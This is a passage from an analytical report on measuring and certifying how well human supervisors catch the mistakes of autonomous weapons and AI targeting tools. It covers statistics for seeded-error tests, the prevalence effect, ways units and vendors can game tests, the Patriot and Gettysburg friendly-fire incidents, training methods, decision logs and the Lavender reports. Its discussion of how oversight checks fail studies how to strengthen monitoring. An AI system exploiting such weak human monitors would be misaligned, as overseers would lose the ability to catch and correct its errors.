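The supervisor who caught 14 of 20 wrong attacks has a measured catch rate of 70%, but the true rate could be quite different. A simple method by the statisticians Alan Agresti and Brent Coull adds two catches and two misses to the count, which gives 16 out of 24, or 0.667. The 95% interval is then:

0.667 ± 1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333 / 24)

The 95% confidence interval for the supervisor's detection rate runs from about 48% to 86%. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The result is therefore compatible with a supervisor who misses anywhere from one in seven to about half of the wrong attacks. Halving the width of the interval would require about four times as many wrong attacks in the test.

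| Errors | Caught | 95% interval | Hours needed at two errors an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48–86% | 10 |
| 80 | 56 | 59–79% | 40 |
| 320 | 224 | 65–75% | 160 |

Testers need many seeded errors to show that a supervisor's catch rate is high. A supervisor with a true catch rate of 95% has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching n errors in a row. That chance first drops below 5% at n = 59, so testers who want to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 95% need 59 seeded errors with none missed.

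Many good supervisors would fail a test that requires them to catch all 59 errors. A supervisor who catches 98% of errors on average has only a 30% chance of passing. If the testers use 181 errors and allow four misses, the standard of proof stays the same, but that supervisor's chance of passing rises to about 70%.

The pass mark should depend on the mission. With C at 9 and a false-veto rate of 5%, the invented mission is worth 17.1 − 18 × (1 − catch rate) units an hour. A commander who wouldn't launch for less than about 10 units an hour needs a supervisor with a catch rate of at least 60%. Testers could show with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 60% by using 150 errors and requiring 101 catches. A supervisor whose true rate is 70% would pass about four times in five. Requiring only that supervisors catch 60% of the errors in the test would be a much weaker standard, because someone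 with a true rate of 50% could pass a 20-error test by luck. The test also needs a separate limit on the false-veto rate.

At two errors an hour, 150 errors take 75 hours of simulated missions. Testers will want to save time by planting errors more densely.

### When mistakes are rare

Tests that contain many problems overstate how well supervisors catch rare ones, because people miss a larger share of what they seldom see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

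Experts doing their own jobs show the effect too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Further experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that when targets became rare, sensitivity (the d′ of signal detection theory) stayed about the same, but people demanded more evidence before reporting a target. In the invented mission, a supervisor with a d′ of 2.2 might have no bias toward approving or vetoing in a test where half of the attacks are wrong, and so catch 86% of the wrong ones. In the field, where one attack in ten is wrong, the same supervisor might become more reluctant to veto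 and catch 70%, in which case the test would have overstated the catch rate by 16 percentage points.

The most reliable correction is to run the test at the error rate expected in the field, but this becomes very slow as weapons improve. If the invented system were wrong only 1% of the time, the test would need about 295 hours instead of 30 to produce the 59 errors.

A cheaper correction combines two kinds of session. Testers measure d′ in a dense test, then measure the false-veto rate in long sessions at the realistic error rate, which need few seeded errors because nearly every attack is correct. Rearranging the formula for d′ gives:

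z(catch rate) = d′ + z(false-veto rate)

With a d′ of 2.2 and a false-veto rate of 5%, the predicted catch rate is about 70%. The prediction assumes that the two bell curves have equal widths and that sensitivity doesn't drop during hours of quiet, so testers should still plant some errors in the long sessions to check the prediction.

Hiding the error rate from the supervisors is unlikely to solve the problem, since they can infer it from what they see. Practice rounds can also spoil a realistic session. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with full feedback, kept people more willing to report targets later, when targets were rare. A force could use such bursts in real operations, but if it doesn't, supervisors shouldn't get one just before the test.

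### What the 2025 guidebook asks for

The Department of Defense's guidebook covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still changing the system. In operational testing, which comes later, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions. According to the guidebook, testers evaluating a team of people and autonomous machines should measure situation awareness, communication and whether everyone knows who controls what, rather than rely only on questionnaires about what users thought. They should also take account of stress, workload and fatigue. For collaboration, the guidebook suggests measures including accuracy, response time and how far the result met the commander's intent.

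For a person in the loop, the advice is that testers should concentrate on whether the display supports an informed decision. For a person on the loop, they should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. But a system that misclassifies an ambulance as a troop carrier with high confidence will detect no anomaly and raise no alert, so a test built around alerts would miss the errors for which the supervisor matters most.

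The guidebook also recommends analysing, before testing begins, how control could go wrong. One team did this for an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight test. It found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some procedures for transferring control between the human and the machine had been ambiguous.

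The guidebook suggests using existing standards of human proficiency as baselines. This is close to the people-alone condition, but the purpose is to judge the machine, and the tools for it were still in development. The pages on human-machine teams set no number of trials, error rate or pass mark, and they acknowledge that current measures don't establish how effective a team is. The guidebook also leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, so a tester of target-recommendation software would need other guidance.

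### Gaming the test

Both the company that makes a weapon and the service that wants it have reasons to make the test easy. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 letter in which officials promised that the Pentagon would expand or cut autonomous systems based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat. Buying on evidence is a good principle, but it may increase the incentive to design tests that produce flattering results.

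The simplest way for a unit to inflate its score is to choose which supervisors take the test. Suppose supervisors' true catch rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If the unit sends its best quarter, they will average about 83%, even though the weapon, display and training are the same. Choosing supervisors at random from the whole roster prevents this.

Coaching is harder to police, because crews need training from people who know the system. A company's instructors could teach them to recognise a real ambulance, but could also tell them that ambulances in this simulator always come up the eastern road. The crews should receive only the course that every unit will later get, and the company's staff should stay out of the room during the test.

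Scenarios can leak through coaching or soldiers who have already taken the test. Testers can check for this by mixing old scenarios with new ones of equal difficulty. If a group catches 36 of 40 errors in the old scenarios and 28 of 40 in the new, the difference is unlikely to be luck, and testers should count only the new scenarios.

Repeated attempts also help weak candidates. A supervisor with a true catch rate of 95% has about a 5% chance of catching 59 errors in a row, but a 39% chance of doing it at least once in ten attempts. Testers should therefore record every attempt, including abandoned ones, and decide beforehand which technical faults justify discarding a run.

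These safeguards depend on who controls the list of crews, the scenarios and the records. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the operational testers withhold the test data together with a "trusted agent", whom they and the programme manager appoint jointly. A programme manager usually wants the programme to succeed, so the testers should choose the crews and keep at least some scenarios to themselves.

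### Who can still check

The US military services have their own operational test organisations. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees their test design for programmes on its list and reports to Congress. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that a service needs such an office to tell it whether it tested properly, because programme managers and builders may not.

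In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to cut its staff from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). Former officials told Defense One that the cut might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions but might not affect safety.

In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the congressional watchdog, the remaining staff who assess individual weapons said they had since received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The audit also found that a halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

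The office has since regained some posts. GAO figures show it had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare team recovered least, going from 19 positions to four and then five. The office's list also shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, which left many weapons without this outside check.

The Pentagon has a faster route for fielding new systems, called the middle tier of acquisition. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on that route, so a new autonomous weapon could easily be left off it. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the route to avoid some operational tests.

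AI expertise is also scarce. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which helps teach programme staff the department's guidelines, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

A service could still carry out every step of a good test for the invented mission, but someone outside the service is less likely to examine the plan. A reviewer with one afternoon could at least ask how the service chose the crews, who had seen the scenarios, how many errors the test contained and how many attempts the final report left out.

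The public has less chance to ask because in 2026 the office removed its reports from its public website, including some that had been available for years, although the law requires it to publish the annual ones. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives the official explanation that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That risk is real for a list of the decoys that fool a particular weapon, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the number of seeded errors in a test or how the testers chose the crew.

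## Training and certifying the people who oversee

A good test can show that crews miss a weapon's mistakes, but it doesn't teach them to catch more. The US Army faced this problem after its Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two coalition aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The operators were qualified, and they did roughly what they had been trained to do.

### What the Patriot crews saw

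In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The crew's radar display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. It then fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

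The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other air traffic. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

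Training was another factor, because Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised against generic threats instead of learning to identify false alarms. The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Army psychologist John Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting systems to their users. If he is right, even a crew trained to spot false alarms would have had little chance to do so.

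After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared on the displays. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order allowed them to fire, and one launcher did. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference and thinks the interceptor's own seeker then found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

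*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who had accompanied the battalion, gives a fuller account from unnamed sources. Riggs writes that the symbol looked more credible than earlier false tracks, that several batteries appeared to be tracking the missile, and that its predicted point of impact was the battery that fired. The operators could have opened a tab showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the battery fired before they checked it. At another battery about 100 miles to the south, the symbol for White's flight leader changed to a missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they waited to check the flight data and held fire.

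That battery had more time, so the comparison doesn't prove that its crew was better. But it shows that a simple check could work, and instructors can teach one. They could not easily rehearse the situation, though, because the manufacturer's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks that had been appearing for weeks.

Agreement between crews also gave false reassurance. According to a December 2004 Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Supervisors need to learn that three opinions based on linked displays are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

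### How far training was to blame

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But the board found that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence units shared too little information. It also found Patriot's largely automatic protocol poorly suited to the war. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but those nine missiles arrived over 30 days in which the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

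Hawley led a separate study for the Army in 2004 and found that the causes went back years. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but this information never reached the training courses. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had also shortened training and put less experienced people on the crews. Units judged crews by how well they performed set routines, so a crew could look ready without having faced a situation the routines didn't fit. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

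The causes of the 2003 Patriot friendly-fire errors persisted after they were known. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, crews completed their training events but missed their performance goals, and similar friendly-fire errors were still frequent. By 2017, according to Hawley, trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, operators still changed jobs before becoming truly proficient, and similar mistakes recurred when tests departed from the script.

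Others put more of the blame on the machine. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites the Patriot incidents, among other cases, to argue that flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop software contribute to accidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems that operators cannot correct once a weapon is in service, so certification should come before the contract. The British inquiry's list partly supports this, because crew training could not have narrowed the criteria that a Tornado could meet. But a crew that knew how broad the criteria were might have hesitated before firing. The record doesn't show how much difference better training alone would have made.

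### The Navy's approach with Aegis

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis in 2024. Both can identify a radar track and fire without human action, and both let a person halt the engagement. But Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. Aegis crews can activate automatic functions separately, such as one that only queries aircraft or one that removes weather clutter from the display. Two people in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements, whereas several qualified sailors help identify a track on Aegis and can do it manually even when the system is running automatically.

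The Navy also taught its crews to expect faults. A 1991 training manual warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that didn't reply. But if time was short, they were to assume the contact was an enemy, so a Tornado with a failed transponder might still have been shot down.

The Navy has had disasters too. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988 after Aegis had identified it correctly. On 22 December 2024, a month after CSET published its study, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident, in which nobody died,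 to many problems, some of them systemic.

The comparison supports CSET's view that such choices can reduce or worsen automation bias. It doesn't establish which service makes fewer mistakes, because that would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each service tracked and under what conditions.

### Training methods with some trial evidence

The best-supported training method is to let trainees experience the machine's failures. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during practice later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not always enough. For the invented mission, some practice sessions should include proposed attacks on ambulances. Instructors would also need to track the false-veto rate, since a trainee who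 has seen many mistakes may start vetoing everything.

Trainees can also learn where the system tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong told some of their 225 participants how accurate an AI was on particular kinds of image or text. These descriptions could improve the combined accuracy of person and AI, partly because they helped people recognise the AI's mistakes and partly because people relied on it more where it was strong. The method is easy to copy. If testers pass on what they know, a supervisor could learn in a minute that the software confuses ambulances with troop carriers on the same chassis.

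Calibrating trust means matching it to how often the machine is right in the current situation. Suppose Patriot had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, that would produce about four false warnings alongside the nine for real missiles, so nearly a third of missile warnings would be false. A crew told that the system is "right 9,999 times in 10,000" will probably trust a warning more than one told that "three warnings in ten are false", though both statements describe the same system.

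John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested a related idea in a flight simulator, where an aid advised pilots about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence had fewer icing-related stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. The improvement came from the display, so teaching the same figures in a classroom might not help as much.

Another method is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people AI advice using several designs that made them think first, including one that required an initial decision before the advice appeared. Together these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants liked them least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. An instructor could show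 trainee supervisors each vehicle without the system's label and ask them to classify it. The habit of deciding first might fade at a real console, where the system announces a vehicle and labels it at the same time.

Operators can also lose manual skill when a machine does most of the work. CSET cites the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and, amid many confusing alerts, failed to recognise the stall. Analysts worried that automation had left pilots with too little practice for such moments, although the alerts were also to blame.

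Experiments suggest that some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their instrument scanning and hand flying were still fairly good. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without the computer and recognising instrument failures. A supervisor may therefore need more practice in working out what is happening than in using the controls.

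A medical study examined a task more like the supervisor's search for rare errors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the doctors began using AI to find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Still, a force that wants supervisors to recognise an ambulance unaided should have them identify vehicles without the software from time to time.

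### Methods that experts only recommend

No trial described so far compared training courses for weapon crews. The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot training include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and Hawley recommends "tough cases" that stretch a trainee's understanding. Both ideas are sensible given the accidents and the laboratory results, but neither source measured how many more mistakes crews catch after such training. Hawley also warns that it is hard to use simulators to prepare people for extreme situations, which is when they most need to intervene.

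*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop judgement through practice and will lose it if they habitually defer to machines. It calls for military academies to make officers record the reasoning behind their decisions, have colleagues challenge it, and maintain a way of working without AI. The argument rests mainly on military theory. Written reasoning would at least give assessors something to examine, but an officer can write a persuasive justification for a decision the software made.

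An armed force could test any of these methods by randomly assigning supervisors to the existing course or to a course of the same length that includes more failures, then testing both groups on the same unseen missions three months later. Suppose the new course raised the catch rate from 60% to 70%. If each supervisor faced 20 seeded errors and each supervisor's decisions were as correlated as in the earlier example (ρ = 0.1), the trial would need about 50 supervisors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. An army could run a trial of that size more easily than a single base could.

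### Time to proficiency as a requirement

How long training should last depends partly on the weapon. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes making time to proficiency a formal requirement for new systems, alongside range, reliability and lethality. Its author spent more than 20 years in US Army air defence and is now a vice president at Leonardo DRS, a defence contractor. He discloses a commercial stake in how the government writes performance requirements, and a company with easy-to-learn consoles would benefit from such a requirement.

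The proposed measure is the time from an operator's first use of the system until a representative operator can perform the mission under realistic pressure without a trainer's prompts. That operator would have to recognise a problem, choose a sound response, recover from an error and explain the decision afterwards. Completing a course or passing a written test would not be enough. A first-hand account of missile tests at White Sands describes how a system could work exactly as designed while its crew was still "borrowing confidence" from an engineer standing nearby.

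One objection is that this would add a requirement when the Pentagon is trying to remove them so that it can buy weapons faster. The author replies that a system delivered quickly is still late if it sits unused while soldiers learn it, although nobody records that delay. He cites a 2024 GAO review of six priority Army programmes, all of which gave soldiers equipment before the Army had finished all the required planning, which covers training among other things. The reply is persuasive about what officials should measure, but less so about making the measure a condition of delivery, because a unit under attack may prefer an awkward weapon now to one that is easier to use next year.

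Critics could also object that the measure is hard to take and easy to manipulate, because a vendor could give the test operators extra training. The proposed answer is for the government to choose the operators and limit the vendor's access to them, as in other operational tests.

The way testers summarise training times can also change which console looks better. Suppose that eight of ten trainees on one console become proficient in an average of six days, and the other two never do. On a second console, all ten become proficient within 12 days, with an average of nine. The first console looks better if testers average only the trainees who succeeded, but only the second would meet a requirement that nine in ten operators be proficient within 12 days.

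Judging consoles by how quickly people learn them may also favour those that hide uncertainty. People quickly learn to press "approve" on a simple display, and they would seem proficient on a day with few problems. Requiring operators to recognise problems guards against this only if the test includes enough problems. The author wants soldiers ready within days, but the 150-error test described earlier would take one supervisor 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour days. Testers who are rating the console rather than each person could divide the errors among 15 operators. Each would then need five hours, but the result would be somewhat less precise.

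### Certifying for a task and a software version

A supervisor who is proficient at one task may not be proficient at another. For example, someone who reliably spots mistakes when overseeing one system over open desert may not do so when overseeing three systems over a town. A useful certificate would therefore name the kind of target, the terrain, the number of systems and the software version it covers.

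The case for certifying machines by task is similar. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, looks at results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In all six attempts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but it failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols compares such records to the task-based certification in the Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems, and wants commanders to give each AI agent only the tasks it has qualified for. His experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby project, but METR's uneven results are a good reason to distrust an overall grade.

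A software update can make a supervisor's certificate out of date even if the supervisor's skill has not changed. The supervisor in the earlier example catches 95% of errors involving tractors and 45% of those involving ambulances. Suppose an update to the hypothetical system removes nine of the ten tractor errors it makes over ten missions. Ambulance errors then make up a larger share of those that remain, so the supervisor catches a smaller percentage of errors overall.

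| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks announced on tractors | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong attacks announced on ambulances | 10 | 10 |
| Expected number caught | 14 | 5.45 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 50% |
| Expected wrong attacks carried out | 6 | 5.55 |

The update removes almost half of the machine's errors, but the supervisor was already catching nearly all of those, so the number of wrong attacks carried out hardly falls. A supervisor certified as catching 70% of the machine's errors now catches only half of those that remain. The next training course should concentrate on ambulances.

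Updates can also change what people have to do. After the 2006 Patriot test, according to Hawley, the Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new software required more skill than the Army's training standard gave operators, but this problem was largely ignored in the request to release the software. CSET gives an example from civil aviation. Boeing added software that could push the 737 Max's nose down and did not explain it well to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing's safety analysis had assumed.

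Full recertification after every software update would reduce readiness. If updates came every 30 days and crews needed three days to regain their standard, they would be unready a tenth of the time. A force could reserve the full test for updates that alter the display, the target description or the pattern of errors, and use a shorter test with seeded errors for the rest. People outside the software team should decide which updates require the full test, and units should keep the old version running until enough supervisors have passed on the new one.

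### The 80% gunner and the 98.8% algorithm

Any certificate needs a pass mark, and existing pass marks can be low. General Murray recalled that tank gunners needed 80% on flash cards. In Small Wars Journal, Wesley and Poynton compare that mark with the algorithms' 98.8% and ask what armed forces are protecting if they treat human action as the safety standard.

The tests may differ in difficulty, and the two figures also measure different things. Eighty per cent was the minimum score for a gunner to qualify, so the average gunner presumably did better, whereas 98.8% was what the algorithms achieved. A gunner in a real tank can also ask the commander or listen to the radio, which a flash-card test doesn't measure. If 500 weapons run the same algorithm, they may all make the same mistake, while 500 gunners are more likely to make different ones.

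An accuracy of 98.8% may not be enough, either. A system that correctly recognised 98.8% of friendly sorties would have misidentified about 490 of the 41,000 that the coalition flew over Iraq. A fair comparison would give trained gunners and the algorithm the same images, some showing smoke, decoys or unfamiliar vehicles. It would count friendly vehicles mistaken for enemies separately from enemies missed.

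Murray's contrast still poses a problem for anyone who wants the gunner to check the machine. Suppose the software announces 1,000 attacks, of which 12 are wrong, and a gunner who is right 80% of the time vetoes every attack they disagree with. If their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the gunner will stop about ten wrong attacks and 198 correct ones. These vetoes are worthwhile only if a wrong attack is at least 21 times as bad as a correct one is good. Supervisors of accurate machines therefore need to meet a stricter standard than 80%, or they should veto only when they have strong evidence or information the software lacks.

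### Who would own the training

Someone has to set these standards and keep trained people in the job. On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, created Project Agincourt, a team that is to prepare a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set the team's first deadlines, which were to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The memo's mission statement, as quoted in the article, is about building and sustaining affordable unmanned systems at scale and does not mention how well people oversee them.

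The National Law Review lists a joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. The services would still do most of the buying. The Army has already ordered an expansion of its own career fields for robotics and unmanned systems.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has a rival plan in its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027. It would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and career fields, and authority over operational testing. The House bill has no matching provision, so the plan may not survive.

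Dedicated career fields could solve one of the problems Hawley identified, because operators who stay in the same line of work have time to become experts. But they could also produce excellent drone pilots and mechanics who have never practised vetoing a bad attack. Both plans put training and operational testing under one organisation, which would have an interest in finding that its courses work. An outside examiner could set the certification tests for supervisors instead.

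At Army Cyber Command, staff watch AI agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised, according to Ceder in Military Times. Each agent has the same work role as a human. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, described this arrangement at an Army conference and said that so far all the work still has a person in the loop.

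Deciding task by task is sensible, but the board's evidence depends on how many mistakes its observers notice. If observers who catch every mistake see none in 50 runs of a task, the agent's true error rate could still be nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence limit. If they catch only 70% of mistakes, it could be more than 8%. The board would need to test its observers with seeded errors before relying on their reports.

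## Checking oversight in real operations

Outside the simulator, reviewers seldom have complete ground truth, so they depend heavily on whatever the unit recorded at the time. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Reviewers need a record of much more than the approval itself to find out how and why it was given.

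### What a decision log should contain

For one veto in the invented mission, an adequate record might look like this.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| What the system showed | Thermal image from 900 metres, with part of the vehicle behind a wall |
| Stated confidence | Troop carrier, 0.93 |
| Alternatives | Ambulance, 0.05; lorry, 0.02 |
| What the supervisor opened | The enlarged image, but not the map of medical sites |
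| Times | Announced 14:32:05, image opened 14:32:11, decision 14:32:48 |
| Decision | Veto |
| Reason | "Tall, square rear body, could be an ambulance" |

The log should store the image exactly as it appeared on the supervisor's screen, because a reviewer who later opens the original sensor data may see a sharper picture. The log should also identify the software version and the order in force. Supervisors should give their reason before anyone learns what the vehicle was. Typing a sentence for each of the 20 announcements would take time away from the next image, so they could speak the reason or choose it from a short menu.

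Some of these records are hard to keep. A drone that explodes on its target destroys any records it hasn't transmitted, and jamming may stop it from transmitting them. The Senate's draft defence bill would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, which would cover the machine's part of the log.

Even a few timestamps can show how long a mistake continued. In 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes Navy investigators' finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. During that time, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. To judge the captain fairly, a reviewer would also need to know which of these messages reached him or her.

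### What remains hidden without ground truth

An assessor can use the logs to calculate the override rate, the spread of review times and how often the supervisor opened the map before allowing an attack. The assessor can also show the recorded screens to other qualified supervisors. If nine out of ten would have vetoed an attack that went ahead, the attack should be investigated, although the nine could be mistaken.

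The catch rate, the false-veto rate and d′ require ground truth, which is usually unavailable for vetoed attacks. Suppose investigators identify all 177 vehicles attacked in the ten invented missions and find six mistakes, but nobody checks the 23 vehicles that the supervisor spared. The catch rate could be anything from zero, if all 23 vetoes were wrong, to 79%, if all were right and the supervisor caught 23 of 29 wrongly chosen targets. The false-veto rate could be anything from 0% to 12%.

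The force could narrow the range by sending a reconnaissance drone after a random sample of the spared vehicles. If the drone followed eight and found that five were not enemy armour, about 14 of the 23 vetoes were probably right, for a catch rate of about 70%. The rough 95% interval, 54% to 77%, is still wide but much more informative. The sample has to be random because a crew allowed to choose would probably follow the vehicles it felt sure about.

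Investigators who know what type of vehicle was attacked may still be unable to tell whether the attack was lawful, because the wreck and the log might not show whether the crew had been trying to surrender.

### Planting mistakes in live work

Airports already test screeners during ordinary shifts. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the machine shows that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the real bag. If the screener misses the threat, the machine displays a message. Because the airport knows which threats it projected, it can measure how often screeners catch them without relying on real threats.

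Adrian Schwaninger, Franziska Hofer and Olive Wetter (2007) used projected threats to test computer-based training, and found that trained screeners caught more of them on the job, including types the course had not covered. But Hofer and Schwaninger had warned in 2005 that an airport must pool a screener's results over time to have enough to judge that person. They also recommended a large and representative library of threats.

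A good score on projected images doesn't show that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake weapons or explosives through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered passenger searches as well as X-ray screening. The Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that the US Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) projection data were incomplete. Covert tests by an independent contractor also suggested that the TSA's own had overstated how well screeners performed.

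Seeded errors are more dangerous with weapons than in baggage screening, where a bag can wait, because an attack may have a deadline and a supervisor reviewing a false announcement isn't looking at a real one. In the earlier arrangement, the system fires 90 seconds after each announcement unless the supervisor vetoes the attack. Reviews take 90 seconds, and the supervisor catches 70% of the wrong attacks they review. Adding one seeded error an hour would let through about one extra wrong attack for every 65 seeded errors, so a check that used 150 seeded errors would let through about two extra wrong attacks.

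That might still be worthwhile if the force used the results, but otherwise the check would only do harm. If the results led to training that raised the catch rate on reviewed attacks from 70% to 75%, the improvement would take about 35 hours of missions to prevent as many wrong attacks as the check had caused.

The check also needs a separate safeguard that stops the weapon when the supervisor misses a seeded error. In a check with 150 errors, the supervisor would miss about 45. Over those 45 misses, a lock that failed once in 1,000 uses would have a 4% chance of releasing at least one attack. False targets could also spread to other units' displays, and the Patriot shootdowns show that a crew may fire on a false track.

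A safer method is to replay recorded announcements at the real console while the supervisor waits for a launch. This removes the surprise, since the supervisor knows nothing is in the air. Seeding suits decision-support systems better, because staffs often prepare target lists days ahead. An examiner could plant a file about a former barracks that is now a clinic, then withdraw it before it went into an order.

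### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published claims by six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating repeats the report's description of personnel as a "rubber stamp" for a system that made errors up to 10% of the time.

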